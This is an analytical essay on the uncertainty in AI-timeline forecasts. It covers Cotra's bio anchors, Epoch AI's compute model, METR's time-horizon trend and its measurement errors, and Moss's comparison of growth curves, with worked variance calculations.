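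### Dividing the date interval between requirement and trend

Suppose the requirement in the invented series is centred 12 orders of magnitude above today's level, with a standard deviation of 3. The median date is then 20 years away. The limits of the 95% interval are the values of τ at which

0.6τ − 12 = ±1.96 × √[9 + 0.09(τ + τ²/12)]

The 9 is the variance of the requirement. The rest of the bracket is Farmer and Lafond's variance for the trend, assuming the size of the shocks is known. Dropping either part shows how much it contributes.

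| What is uncertain | 95% interval, years from now | Width in years |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement only | 10 to 30 | 20 |
| Trend only | 14 to 30 | 16 |
| Both | 9 to 35 | 26 |

At 20 years, uncertainty about the requirement accounts for about two-thirds of the variance, and uncertainty about the trend accounts for the other third. A forecaster who ignored the trend's uncertainty would report an interval about a quarter too narrow. Nearly all of the missing width is at the late end, which should be 35 years instead of 30.

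A standard deviation of 6 for the requirement is closer to Cotra's spread. With that value, ignoring the trend's uncertainty narrows the interval by only about a tenth, again from the late side. But these figures assume a constant growth rate. If the growth rate instead follows a random walk with yearly shocks of 0.1, the trend's variance at 20 years is about 26, nearly three times the 9 used in the table.

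### Barnett's objection

Cotra used a single forecast for each of the trends in prices, algorithms and spending. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), Matthew Barnett objected that the final distribution therefore left out the uncertainty in those trends. He acknowledged that Cotra had tested other values and had described the forecasts as tentative, but he complained that readers took the distribution, with its median of about 2052, to include all the uncertainty. He thought that if the report had included the uncertainty in the trends, it would hardly have narrowed the range of 10 to 100 years that he believed before reading it.

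Barnett also thought Cotra's hardware forecast was too optimistic. The price of compute had halved about every 3.5 years over the previous decade, but Cotra assumed it would halve every 2.5 years. She had reasoned that the older, faster trend had lasted longer and continued through several changes of technology, and that Nvidia's newest chip was a large improvement. He gave only a 20% chance to a lasting return to faster progress.

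Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied in *Replies to Ancient Tweets* (2022) that Cotra's conservative run had already assumed a 3.5-year halving time, a low ceiling on hardware efficiency and other pessimistic inputs, and still gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100. Barnett answered that a median of exactly 2100 only just supported the claim that every version of the analysis pointed to transformative AI this century. A commenter on Barnett's original post argued that adding uncertainty thickens the early tail as well as the late one.

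Karnofsky had defended the method elsewhere as a way to bound AI timelines, not pinpoint them. Barnett's objection matters more for that use, because in the invented series, uncertainty in the trend affects the late bound far more than the middle of the distribution.

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, about hardware prices, spending and algorithms. Hadshar reports that putting their median answers into Cotra's model, with her requirement unchanged, moved the median date from 2050 to about 2090. The biggest cause was spending, which they expected to double every 8.4 years. This 40-year shift is much larger than the table above would suggest, because informed people disagreed about future growth by far more than the statistical error in a past average.

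The superforecasters' spending forecast was too low almost from the start. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and Hadshar notes that an estimate available in 2023 was already higher. Grok 4 cost about $490 million in 2025, half of Cotra's $1 billion. Hardware has also improved faster than either Cotra or Barnett expected. Epoch AI has found that compute per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, which halves the price of compute every 1.7 years.

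Cotra's largest error was in her estimate of algorithmic progress. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compares her assumptions with figures John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in her forecast. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected them to improve by about 30%. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, then assumed slower progress than it had found because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than general ability. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

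At constant rates, covering 12 orders of magnitude takes 22 years with 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years with 10.7-fold annual growth. Barnett was therefore right that the trends needed distributions, although the error was in the opposite direction to what he expected. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, who had also called the model overconfident for using single values.

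The requirement is still in dispute. Alexander finds that keeping only the brain-sized anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's dates. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues in reply that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

### Distributions on every input

In 2023 Epoch AI published a forecasting model with probability distributions on the trends as well as the requirement. The requirement came from the Direct Approach, a method by Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu that replaces biological analogies with scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. They argue that if a judge can't tell a model's scientific papers from those of human experts, the model must be at least as competent as the experts. The judge needs more text to tell the difference as the model's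 error shrinks, so the scaling laws can be used to estimate how much training compute would make a whole paper pass.

The calculation is still very uncertain. With the exponents Epoch AI used, the reducible part of the error falls roughly as compute to the power −0.15, so a text ten times as long needs about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute to pass. Epoch AI's 80% interval for the necessary length was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which alone corresponds to about 13 orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI also had to guess how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal one, and its median guess was 53 times as much. Because the method gives an upper bound, Epoch AI then compressed the distribution by a factor of 5/7 towards 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time.

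Epoch AI drew the trends' growth rates and ceilings at random. The 80% interval for algorithmic progress in computer vision, for instance, was 0.24 to 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, and another random factor allowed for differences between vision and transformative tasks. Maximum spending on one training run ranged from 0.014% to 1.5% of world output. Several of the other ranges came from internal polls.

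The median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 10th percentile of 2025 and a 90th of 2084. The late side is long because spending and algorithms eventually reach their ceilings. A simulated path that hasn't met the requirement by then approaches it slowly or never reaches it, and 9% of the probability lies after 2100. Until January 2024, Epoch AI's charts left out that 9% by assuming that transformative AI would arrive this century.

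The results don't show how much wider Cotra's interval would have been with uncertain trends, because Epoch AI also changed the requirement and assumed faster growth. Faster growth especially shortens the gap between the 10th percentile and the median, which is four years in Epoch AI's distribution and about 21 in Cotra's.

Epoch AI presented the output as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, not as its authors' overall view. It called its guesses about the requirement "illustrative and highly speculative". The model extrapolates trends without allowing for war, regulation, a depression, or the possibility that compute is the wrong thing to measure.

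Barnett tried to include those risks in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023). He centred the requirement on about 10³² FLOP, with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude. Assuming no major disruption, he expected transformative AI within 15 years. After allowing for delays and errors in the model, he put his median at about 20 years, with a tail of many decades. His published distribution peaks in 2029 and has a median of 2045. Half of its probability lies between about 2032 and 2092, and 22% lies after 2100.

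Barnett gave an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2030, and the interactive model gives 57%. Part of the gap arises because the interactive model counts transformative AI as achieved once enough compute exists, while Barnett required visible effects, such as world output growing 30% in a year. The rest is largely judgement, and he had already raised his probability for the years before 2030 after criticism.

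With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a median of 3.75%. This gap suggests how large the uncertainty about the model could be. Most of the superforecasters evidently did not accept the model, and no distribution over its inputs could represent that disagreement.

### Inputs that slow together

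Epoch AI's model draws spending growth, hardware improvement and algorithmic progress separately. A slow draw for one is then often offset by a fast draw for another, which narrows the distribution of their sum. If the three growth rates have the same standard deviation *s*, and each pair has a correlation of ρ,

variance of total growth = 3*s*²(1 + 2ρ)

Suppose the invented series' growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year is the sum of three inputs, each growing by 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the inputs are independent, total growth has a standard deviation of 0.17, and growth within one standard deviation of the average covers 12 orders of magnitude in 16 to 28 years. The range widens to 14 to 34 years if each pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5, and narrows to 17 to 25 years if the correlation is −0.25.

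There are good reasons to expect a positive correlation. A collapse in investment would reduce both training spending and funding for chip development. A commenter on Barnett's critique who works in the chip industry noted that the cost of a leading factory doubles about every four years, so cheaper compute depends partly on ever larger investment. Barnett argues in the compute-based framework that hardware may also drive algorithmic progress, since some methods work only at large scale and testing new ones takes compute. This would explain why algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates in fields such as computer chess.

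Karnofsky argues that if hardware improves more slowly than expected, developers will partly offset this by putting more effort into software and specialised chips, so a forecaster shouldn't slow the hardware trend without adjusting the other inputs. Barnett agrees that the inputs are linked but expects the opposite effect, because slower hardware progress leaves less compute for testing ideas.

Karnofsky's argument is plausible for a slowdown confined to chips. It is much weaker for a fall in investment, which would leave less money for every alternative. Drawing the inputs independently therefore probably makes the interval too narrow, mainly on the late side. However, Epoch AI notes that extrapolations like its own can overstate the chance of very long timelines by ignoring AI's effects on investment and research, which is a reason to be cautious about widening the interval.

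Cotra did link the requirement to one of the trends, algorithmic progress. She assumed that if the requirement was already low, algorithms would have less room to reduce it further. Low requirements therefore come with slower progress, which narrows the distribution of dates.

At the other extreme, the tournament analysis sets all three inputs to their fast 5% limits at once in its most aggressive case, and all to their slow limits in its most conservative case. The resulting medians range from about 2065 to after 2100, which Hadshar treats as equivalent to a 90% interval. That is correct only if the inputs are perfectly correlated. If they were independent and equally important, the range would cover more than 99% of outcomes.

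### Cotra's later forecasts

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Her most important reason was that she now thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough to qualify, because the resulting systems could help automate the rest of science. She also found that she had underestimated the compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, because she had assumed an older chip, retail rental prices and inefficient use. At her original growth rate of 0.34 orders of magnitude a year, that correction equals about three years of growth.

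Her distribution also narrowed. The time over which her probability rose from 10% to 60% shrank from 32 years (2032 to 2064) to 24 (2026 to 2050). She described the new numbers as volatile and said she had not put much thought into the original trend forecasts. She thought a better model would derive progress in hardware and algorithms from the money and labour going into research, which would also link the inputs to one another.

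In October 2025 Cotra told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that AI would probably outperform the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s. This milestone is narrower than a tenfold increase in economic growth, but she thought such systems might be running factories and making more of their own hardware within another year or two.

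## METR's extrapolation of how long a task AI can do

Cotra and Epoch AI both had to guess how much compute transformative AI would require. Forecasters using METR's time horizon can skip that guess, because it measures what AI models can do and they can extrapolate from the measurements directly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used it to forecast when AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person a month. Its 80% interval spanned about two years, from late 2028 to early 2031, whereas Cotra's distribution covered most of a century.

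### From test results to a trend line

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person about a second, and the longest take about 30 hours. Skilled professionals were timed on most of the tasks, and each task's length was the geometric mean of their successful times. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that lacked a usable human time. Each of 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 tried each task about eight times.

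The analysis has two stages. The first fits a logistic curve to each model's results. For a task that takes a person time *t*,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a β of about 1. On a four-hour task the same curve gives it a 20% chance.

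The second stage fits a straight line to the logarithm of *h* against each model's release date. The fitted line has *h* doubling every 212 days, or growing by 0.52 orders of magnitude a year. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days by randomly resampling the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task 10,000 times, and refitting everything each time. They were more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon, because an unusually hard sample of tasks lowers every model's horizon at once and barely changes the slope.

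### How they built the one-month interval

Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for when the line reaches one month of human work (167 hours) was late 2029. To get an interval for that date, they resampled the tasks, the attempts and the models, varied the settings of the logistic fit, and multiplied each task's length by a random factor that matched the spread among human attempts. Resampling the tasks and attempts accounted for most of the interval's width.

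METR's interval covers measurement error and error in the estimated drift, which are two of the five sources of error in a long-range forecast. It covers measurement error only partly, because independent random factors can't represent a bias that all the long tasks share. It leaves out future shocks, changes in the growth rate, and the possibility that the curve isn't exponential. Kwa and colleagues wrote that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and from doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, neither of which they included in the interval.

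METR also worked out which errors matter most. A one-month horizon is about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, beyond the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1. If o1's true horizon were half as long, AI would reach one month 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would get there 4.8 years later.

### The slope's interval and the range for 2030

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. If horizons double every 212 days from there, they will reach about 320 hours by the start of 2030. Using the ends of the slope's interval instead gives 140 and 1,300 hours, a range that reflects only uncertainty about the slope.

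Shocks would widen the interval. With six years of history and yearly shocks of 0.3 orders of magnitude, as in the invented series, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a 95% interval for 2030 that extends by a factor of about 55 on either side of the central forecast. It runs from 6 hours to nearly 18,000, or about nine years of work. Nobody knows how large the shocks should be, because they can't be separated from errors in the individual horizons. With shocks half as large, the interval still runs from 44 to 2,400 hours.

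By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new set of tasks. Extending the 2025 trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives 8 hours for that date, and the limits of the slope's interval give 6 and 13 hours. The random-walk interval with shocks of 0.3 runs from 1 to 59 hours and easily contains the measured value. With shocks of 0.15, its upper limit is about 22 hours, slightly below the measured value. The change of tasks makes this a rough comparison, but the slope's interval was much too narrow after only 21 months.

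### From seven months to 3.6

Estimates of the doubling time had been falling well before then. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He had seen reasonable arguments for much faster progress, such as an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

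| Estimate | Models or tasks | Doubling time, days | 95% interval | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 | 171 to 249 | 0.5 |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 only | 135 | – | 0.8 |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023, old tasks | 165 | 129 to 211 | 0.7 |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023, new tasks | 131 | 107 to 161 | 0.8 |
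| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024, old tasks | 109 | – | 1.0 |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024, new tasks | 89 | – | 1.2 |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | New, harder tasks | about 110 | – | 1.0 |

Some of the fall in the doubling time comes from the choice of tasks. The old and new estimates since 2023 cover mostly the same models, but the new tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR could not retest the oldest models and reused their old scores.

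The 2025 interval did not allow for a change of this size. Its limits correspond to growth of 0.44 to 0.64 orders of magnitude a year, and the November 2026 estimate is 1.0. The interval covered only average growth up to early 2025, so later growth can't show it was wrong, but the forecast for a one-month horizon assumed that growth would continue at the same rate. A one-month horizon is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach it around September 2027. Even if growth immediately slowed to one doubling every seven months, the date would be about June 2028, still earlier than the 80% interval's lower limit.

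Kwa and colleagues saw a sign of the faster trend. The first version of their study covered nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling time of about six months, with very wide error bars. The 2024 models alone gave about three months. They thought these estimates were too unstable to extrapolate, so they wrote 66 very short tasks that could measure models back to GPT-2. The longer record made the interval much tighter, but only by assuming that growth in 2019 was informative about growth after 2025. They reported the faster trend as a separate scenario, which gave a 50% chance that AI would reach a one-month horizon in 2027 or early 2028, and warned that it came from only six models. A forecaster who put real weight on both trends would have given an interval starting in 2027.

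They also gave reasons growth might speed up, including more training of models to act as agents and AI systems that automate AI research. They expected this automation to matter once horizons reached tens of hours. METR has since found that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Nine months after the original study, Thomas Kwa wrote a note for METR on its limitations. He still stood by the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months and by the extrapolation to a one-month horizon in 2030, and he thought these mattered more than any model's exact horizon. But he knew that growth in 2025 looked faster, and his note puts growth over those nine months at about sixfold, or one doubling every three and a half months. A colleague, Tom Cunningham, had pointed out that most of the longest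 tasks had no human completion times, so a bias in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration. That possible bias was as much a reason to doubt that the old slope still held as to doubt the new one.

The faster growth may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributed the increase to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a sizeable share of compute spending. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

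*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that allowed for some change in slope. In January 2026, Cotra noted that the old trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have accelerated. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original median, if the new tasks are comparable with the old ones.

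### How well METR can measure one model

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, and the upper limit of the 95% interval was 11 times the lower. The limits were three and a half doublings apart, or two years of progress at the rate in the 2025 study. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. With the larger set of tasks, the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes and the interval narrowed to between 2 hours 50 minutes and 12 hours 9 minutes.

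Even with the new tasks, few were long enough to show where the next model, Opus 4.6, started to fail, and the interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Near that ceiling the analyst's choices start to matter too. A research note from METR tried many reasonable alternatives on Opus 4.6, whose standard estimate was about 12 hours:

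- Other curves for the relation between task length and success lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.
- Dropping the 15% of tasks that are public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did very well on five public research-engineering tasks.
- Capping every task's length at eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10 to 15%.
- A correction for random error in the task lengths lowered them by about 30%, though anything from no change to 60% was plausible.

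The first of these occurs because the logistic curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks, where it predicts almost certain success. In the note, changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The horizon fell despite the better record because the curve could now drop more steeply.

Most of the alternatives fall within METR's intervals. But nearly all of them lower the newest models' horizons and leave the older ones unchanged, so they flatten the trend line, which a hard draw of tasks does not. Cutting the latest horizon by 40% lowers it by 0.22 orders of magnitude. Over a seven-year record, that reduces growth by only about 0.03 orders of magnitude a year. Over two years it reduces growth by 0.11 a year, enough to lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to about 150. The short windows that pick up a change in growth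 are therefore also the most sensitive to errors in measuring the longest horizons.

### Errors in the human times

Every time horizon depends on METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. METR's note estimated that 80% of individual human attempt times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. One task contributor complains in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data list the easy version of that person's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

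ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis carried this uncertainty through to the final results. METR treats each task's length as known exactly and ignores failed human attempts. Allowing for uncertain lengths widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%, and counting the failures raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10%. If horizons double every seven months, raising them all by 28 to 47% brings a forecast date forward by about three or four months.

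The slope is stable here because task lengths span a factor of 10,000 or more. Only an error that grows steadily with task length would change it much. ErnestScribbler names one bias that might do this, but it can't be tested with the public data. If METR gave its harder tasks to its better people, the long tasks look shorter than they would for an average professional. Recent models' horizons would then be too low relative to older models', and true growth would be faster than measured. The 10% figure also applies only to a fixed set of tasks. When METR changed the set in January, the effect was twice as large.

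Using human time as the scale has another problem. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that it rises over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Steady progress in ability would appear on METR's chart as a rapid rise from 2 to 30 minutes, which a forecaster could mistake for a change in the growth rate.

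That doesn't seem to have distorted the past trend much. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability directly, and when they rescaled their estimates to match METR's, the two series were almost identical. They don't dispute the exponential growth. But no task in the set they studied takes more than about 30 hours, and there is no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate for tasks of a week or a month. An extrapolation to 167 hours should therefore allow for some uncertainty in the scale itself.

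### If compute growth slows

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker) models the horizon as depending on training compute and better algorithms, and assumes that algorithmic progress itself depends on compute. Since compute and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that horizon growth must be proportional to compute growth. Under a projection in which the growth of OpenAI's compute slows, a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than if the simple trend continued.

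The delay is that long because the milestone is distant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, so reaching one month would take 9.4 doublings, or five and a half years at seven months each. If compute growth fell immediately from fivefold to about twofold a year, and horizon growth slowed in proportion, it would take twelve and a half years.

Proportionality is a strong assumption, and it can't be tested on the data up to 2025, because compute and horizons both grew steadily. Any two quantities that grow at constant rates have growth rates in a constant ratio, whatever causes the growth. If half of the growth in horizons came from ideas that would have arrived regardless of compute, the record up to 2025 would look the same, but the slowdown in compute growth would delay the milestone by about two years instead of seven.

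Later data fit the assumption poorly. Up to 2025, horizons grew 0.52 orders of magnitude a year while training compute grew 0.7, a ratio of about 0.74. Horizons have recently grown 1.0 orders of magnitude a year, which at that ratio would require compute to grow about 22-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute and the leading developers' spending grow only three- to fivefold a year.

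The model could still be right if it counted only the compute used for reinforcement learning, which may have grown much faster from a small base. The slowdown would still come in that case, because reinforcement learning compute can't grow faster than total compute for long. Alternatively, progress may now depend less on compute, because AI research may be accelerating itself without more hardware, which the model assumes can't happen. I would not use seven years as a central estimate of the delay, but a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow should extend the late end of the interval by a few years for distant milestones.

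### Horizons on work inside companies

METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, which is seldom true of real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how well their models do their own staff's research tasks. At 80% success, the horizons he infers from public benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest model available on 1 September 2026, he infers a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so that figure would be about 12 minutes.

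The ratio of 133 is probably too high, because it compares the best model from any developer with OpenAI's models. It also relies on converting Epoch AI's capability index into hours. METR's direct measurements in November reached 27 hours at 50% success, and 80% horizons have usually been a fifth as long as 50% horizons or less. An 80% horizon of about five hours would lower the ratio to 27, close to the ratio for matched models.

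A gap of that size is believable. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's code, so the same horizon is much shorter when measured in staff hours than in contractor hours. In a later note, Kwa estimated that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

A constant gap affects only the level of the trend. A factor of 33 is five doublings, which delays any milestone by about three years at the old pace and a year and a half at the new one. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long, and likewise finds that this moves its dates by no more than about a year.

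Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. That would be a difference in slope, so the delay would be longer for more distant milestones. The evidence for this is weaker, because four months is a short period and staff may hand over harder tasks as models improve. Any tasks that are impossible or badly specified would also hold down an 80% horizon, however capable the model becomes.

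OpenAI's figures for tasks of two to four hours suggest faster growth. Its agents completed 23% of them in March and 46% in October, so their odds of success rose by a factor of 2.9. With a β of 1, the horizon grew by the same factor, doubling about every four and a half months. A shallower curve would imply even faster growth.

Tests on less tidy tasks also suggest that messiness mainly lowers models' success rates rather than slowing their improvement. Kwa and colleagues scored their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or limited resources. Models did worse on the messier half, but success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves. However, none of the tasks scored above 8, and Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score 9 to 15. Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics,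 where a computer can check the answers, and cautions that it may not extend to other work.

METR's November update added some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one task had models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Because no model has succeeded at that task, it gives no information yet about the rate of improvement.

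## Four curves fitted to the same capability data

METR forecast a one-month time horizon by extending a single curve, a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's test results up to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. All four matched the data about equally well. Three reached a time horizon of 125 years, a milestone in one of the AI timeline models, between mid-2028 and late 2033, while the fourth almost never reached it.

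### The item-response model

METR fits a success curve to each AI and then draws a line through the resulting horizons. Moss estimates everything at once, using a kind of model that educational testers have relied on since the 1960s. A student's raw exam score depends on which questions happened to be in the exam, so testers estimate the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together. Here the AIs are the students and the tasks are the questions:

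probability that AI *i* succeeds at task *j* = 1 / (1 + exp[−*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)])

θᵢ is the AI's ability and *b*ⱼ is the task's difficulty. When they are equal, the probability is one half. The discrimination *a*ⱼ sets how sharply the task separates strong AIs from weak ones.

Ability and difficulty have no natural unit, so Moss ties difficulty to *t*, the time the task takes a person:

*b*ⱼ = α + κ log *t*ⱼ + *u*ⱼ

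The last term lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, whereas METR treats them as equally hard. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long.

Ability in turn depends on the release date *d*:

θᵢ = *f*(*d*ᵢ) + *v*ᵢ

Here *f* is the curve, and *v*ᵢ is the AI's own departure from it, since two AIs released on the same day need not be equally capable. The time horizon on the curve is the task length whose average difficulty equals *f*(*d*), so

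log *h* = (*f*(*d*) − α)/κ

If *f* is a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially. If *f* bends upward, growth is superexponential.

### Equal fits and different dates

The linear curve has two parameters. The quadratic adds a term in *d*². The power law raises elapsed time to an exponent that Moss estimates from the data. The saturating curve is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability.

| Curve | One-month horizon, 95% credible interval | 125-year horizon, mean | 125-year horizon, 95% credible interval |
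|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Quadratic | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Power law | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

On the linear curve, horizons double every 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. Going from a one-month horizon to a 125-year horizon takes ten and a half doublings, or nearly four years on the linear curve and about two on the quadratic.

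All four fits had a Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, of 0.067. Moss also left out one result at a time and measured how well the rest predicted it. Those scores differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as a tie.

Both are weak tests of the curve's shape. The model lets each AI depart from the curve and estimates its ability largely from its other results, so it can predict a missing result well even if *f* is wrong. A more demanding test hides all the later AIs. Epoch AI ran one in April 2026 with eight curves. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its forecasts for the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the process. For METR's horizons and two other measures, two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the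 rest. Several accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate.

Later measurements don't settle the question either. The dates in the table imply that the doubling time on the quadratic curve would have fallen to about three months by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured about 3.6 months, which is between that and the linear curve's 4.3 months, but they used different tasks. Their result is evidence against the saturating curve, which should have been flattening out.

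Moss let AI coding tools choose the priors and did not test how sensitive the results were to that choice. Moss also treats the human times as exact, and warns that this makes every interval in the table too narrow.

### Weighting the curves

Each interval in the table assumes that its own curve is right. A forecaster who isn't sure needs a mixture, which gives each curve a probability and combines their distributions. For two curves with weights *w* and 1 − *w*, means *m*₁ and *m*₂, and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂,

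variance = *ws*₁² + (1 − *w*)*s*₂² + *w*(1 − *w*)(*m*₁ − *m*₂)²

Suppose the forecaster gives the linear and quadratic curves equal weight for the 125-year date. Their intervals imply standard deviations of about 7 and 11 months, so the first two terms add up to 85. The means are 31 months apart, so the third term is 31²/4, or 240. Nearly three-quarters of the variance therefore comes from the disagreement between the curves, which neither curve's own interval includes.

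If we approximate Moss's results with skewed distributions that have the same means and limits, the mixture's 95% interval runs from about September 2028 to August 2033. That is 4.9 years, compared with 2.3 for the linear curve and 3.7 for the quadratic. The mixture's median, August 2031, is in the tail of both curves' distributions, with only about a 5% chance of an earlier date under the linear curve and about a 5% chance of a later one under the quadratic.

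The saturating curve has a more drastic effect because it never reaches the threshold, and giving such a curve any weight above 2.5% removes the upper limit of a 95% interval. With equal weights on all four curves, the lower limit is late 2028, the median is late 2031, and there is about a one-in-four chance of never reaching the threshold.

Which curves go into the mixture matters as much as their weights. Moss gives an example that splits the weight between the quadratic and the power law. Their mean dates are only six months apart, so mixing them hardly widens the interval. A forecaster who averages several curves can still leave out most of the uncertainty about shape if the curves all accelerate in much the same way.

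### A curve that reaches infinity

Moss also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior.

A simple curve of this kind shows why. Suppose horizons were growing by *g* doublings a year in September 2024, the average release date in the data, and the singularity comes *D* years after that. The number of doublings gained *x* years later is

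*gx* / (1 − *x*/*D*)

With *g* at 2.8, a straight line gives 3.5 doublings by December 2025. A curve with a singularity in 2034 gives 4.0, and one with a singularity in 2044 gives 3.7. The horizons on those two curves differ by only a factor of 1.2, and refitting *g* for each would shrink the difference further. A single AI's measured horizon is often uncertain by a factor of 2 in each direction, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

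The data are therefore about equally probable under either date, so the posterior stays close to the prior. A singularity due within two or three years would already have bent the curve noticeably, but for later dates a forecaster's posterior mostly reflects the prior.

### Replies from METR

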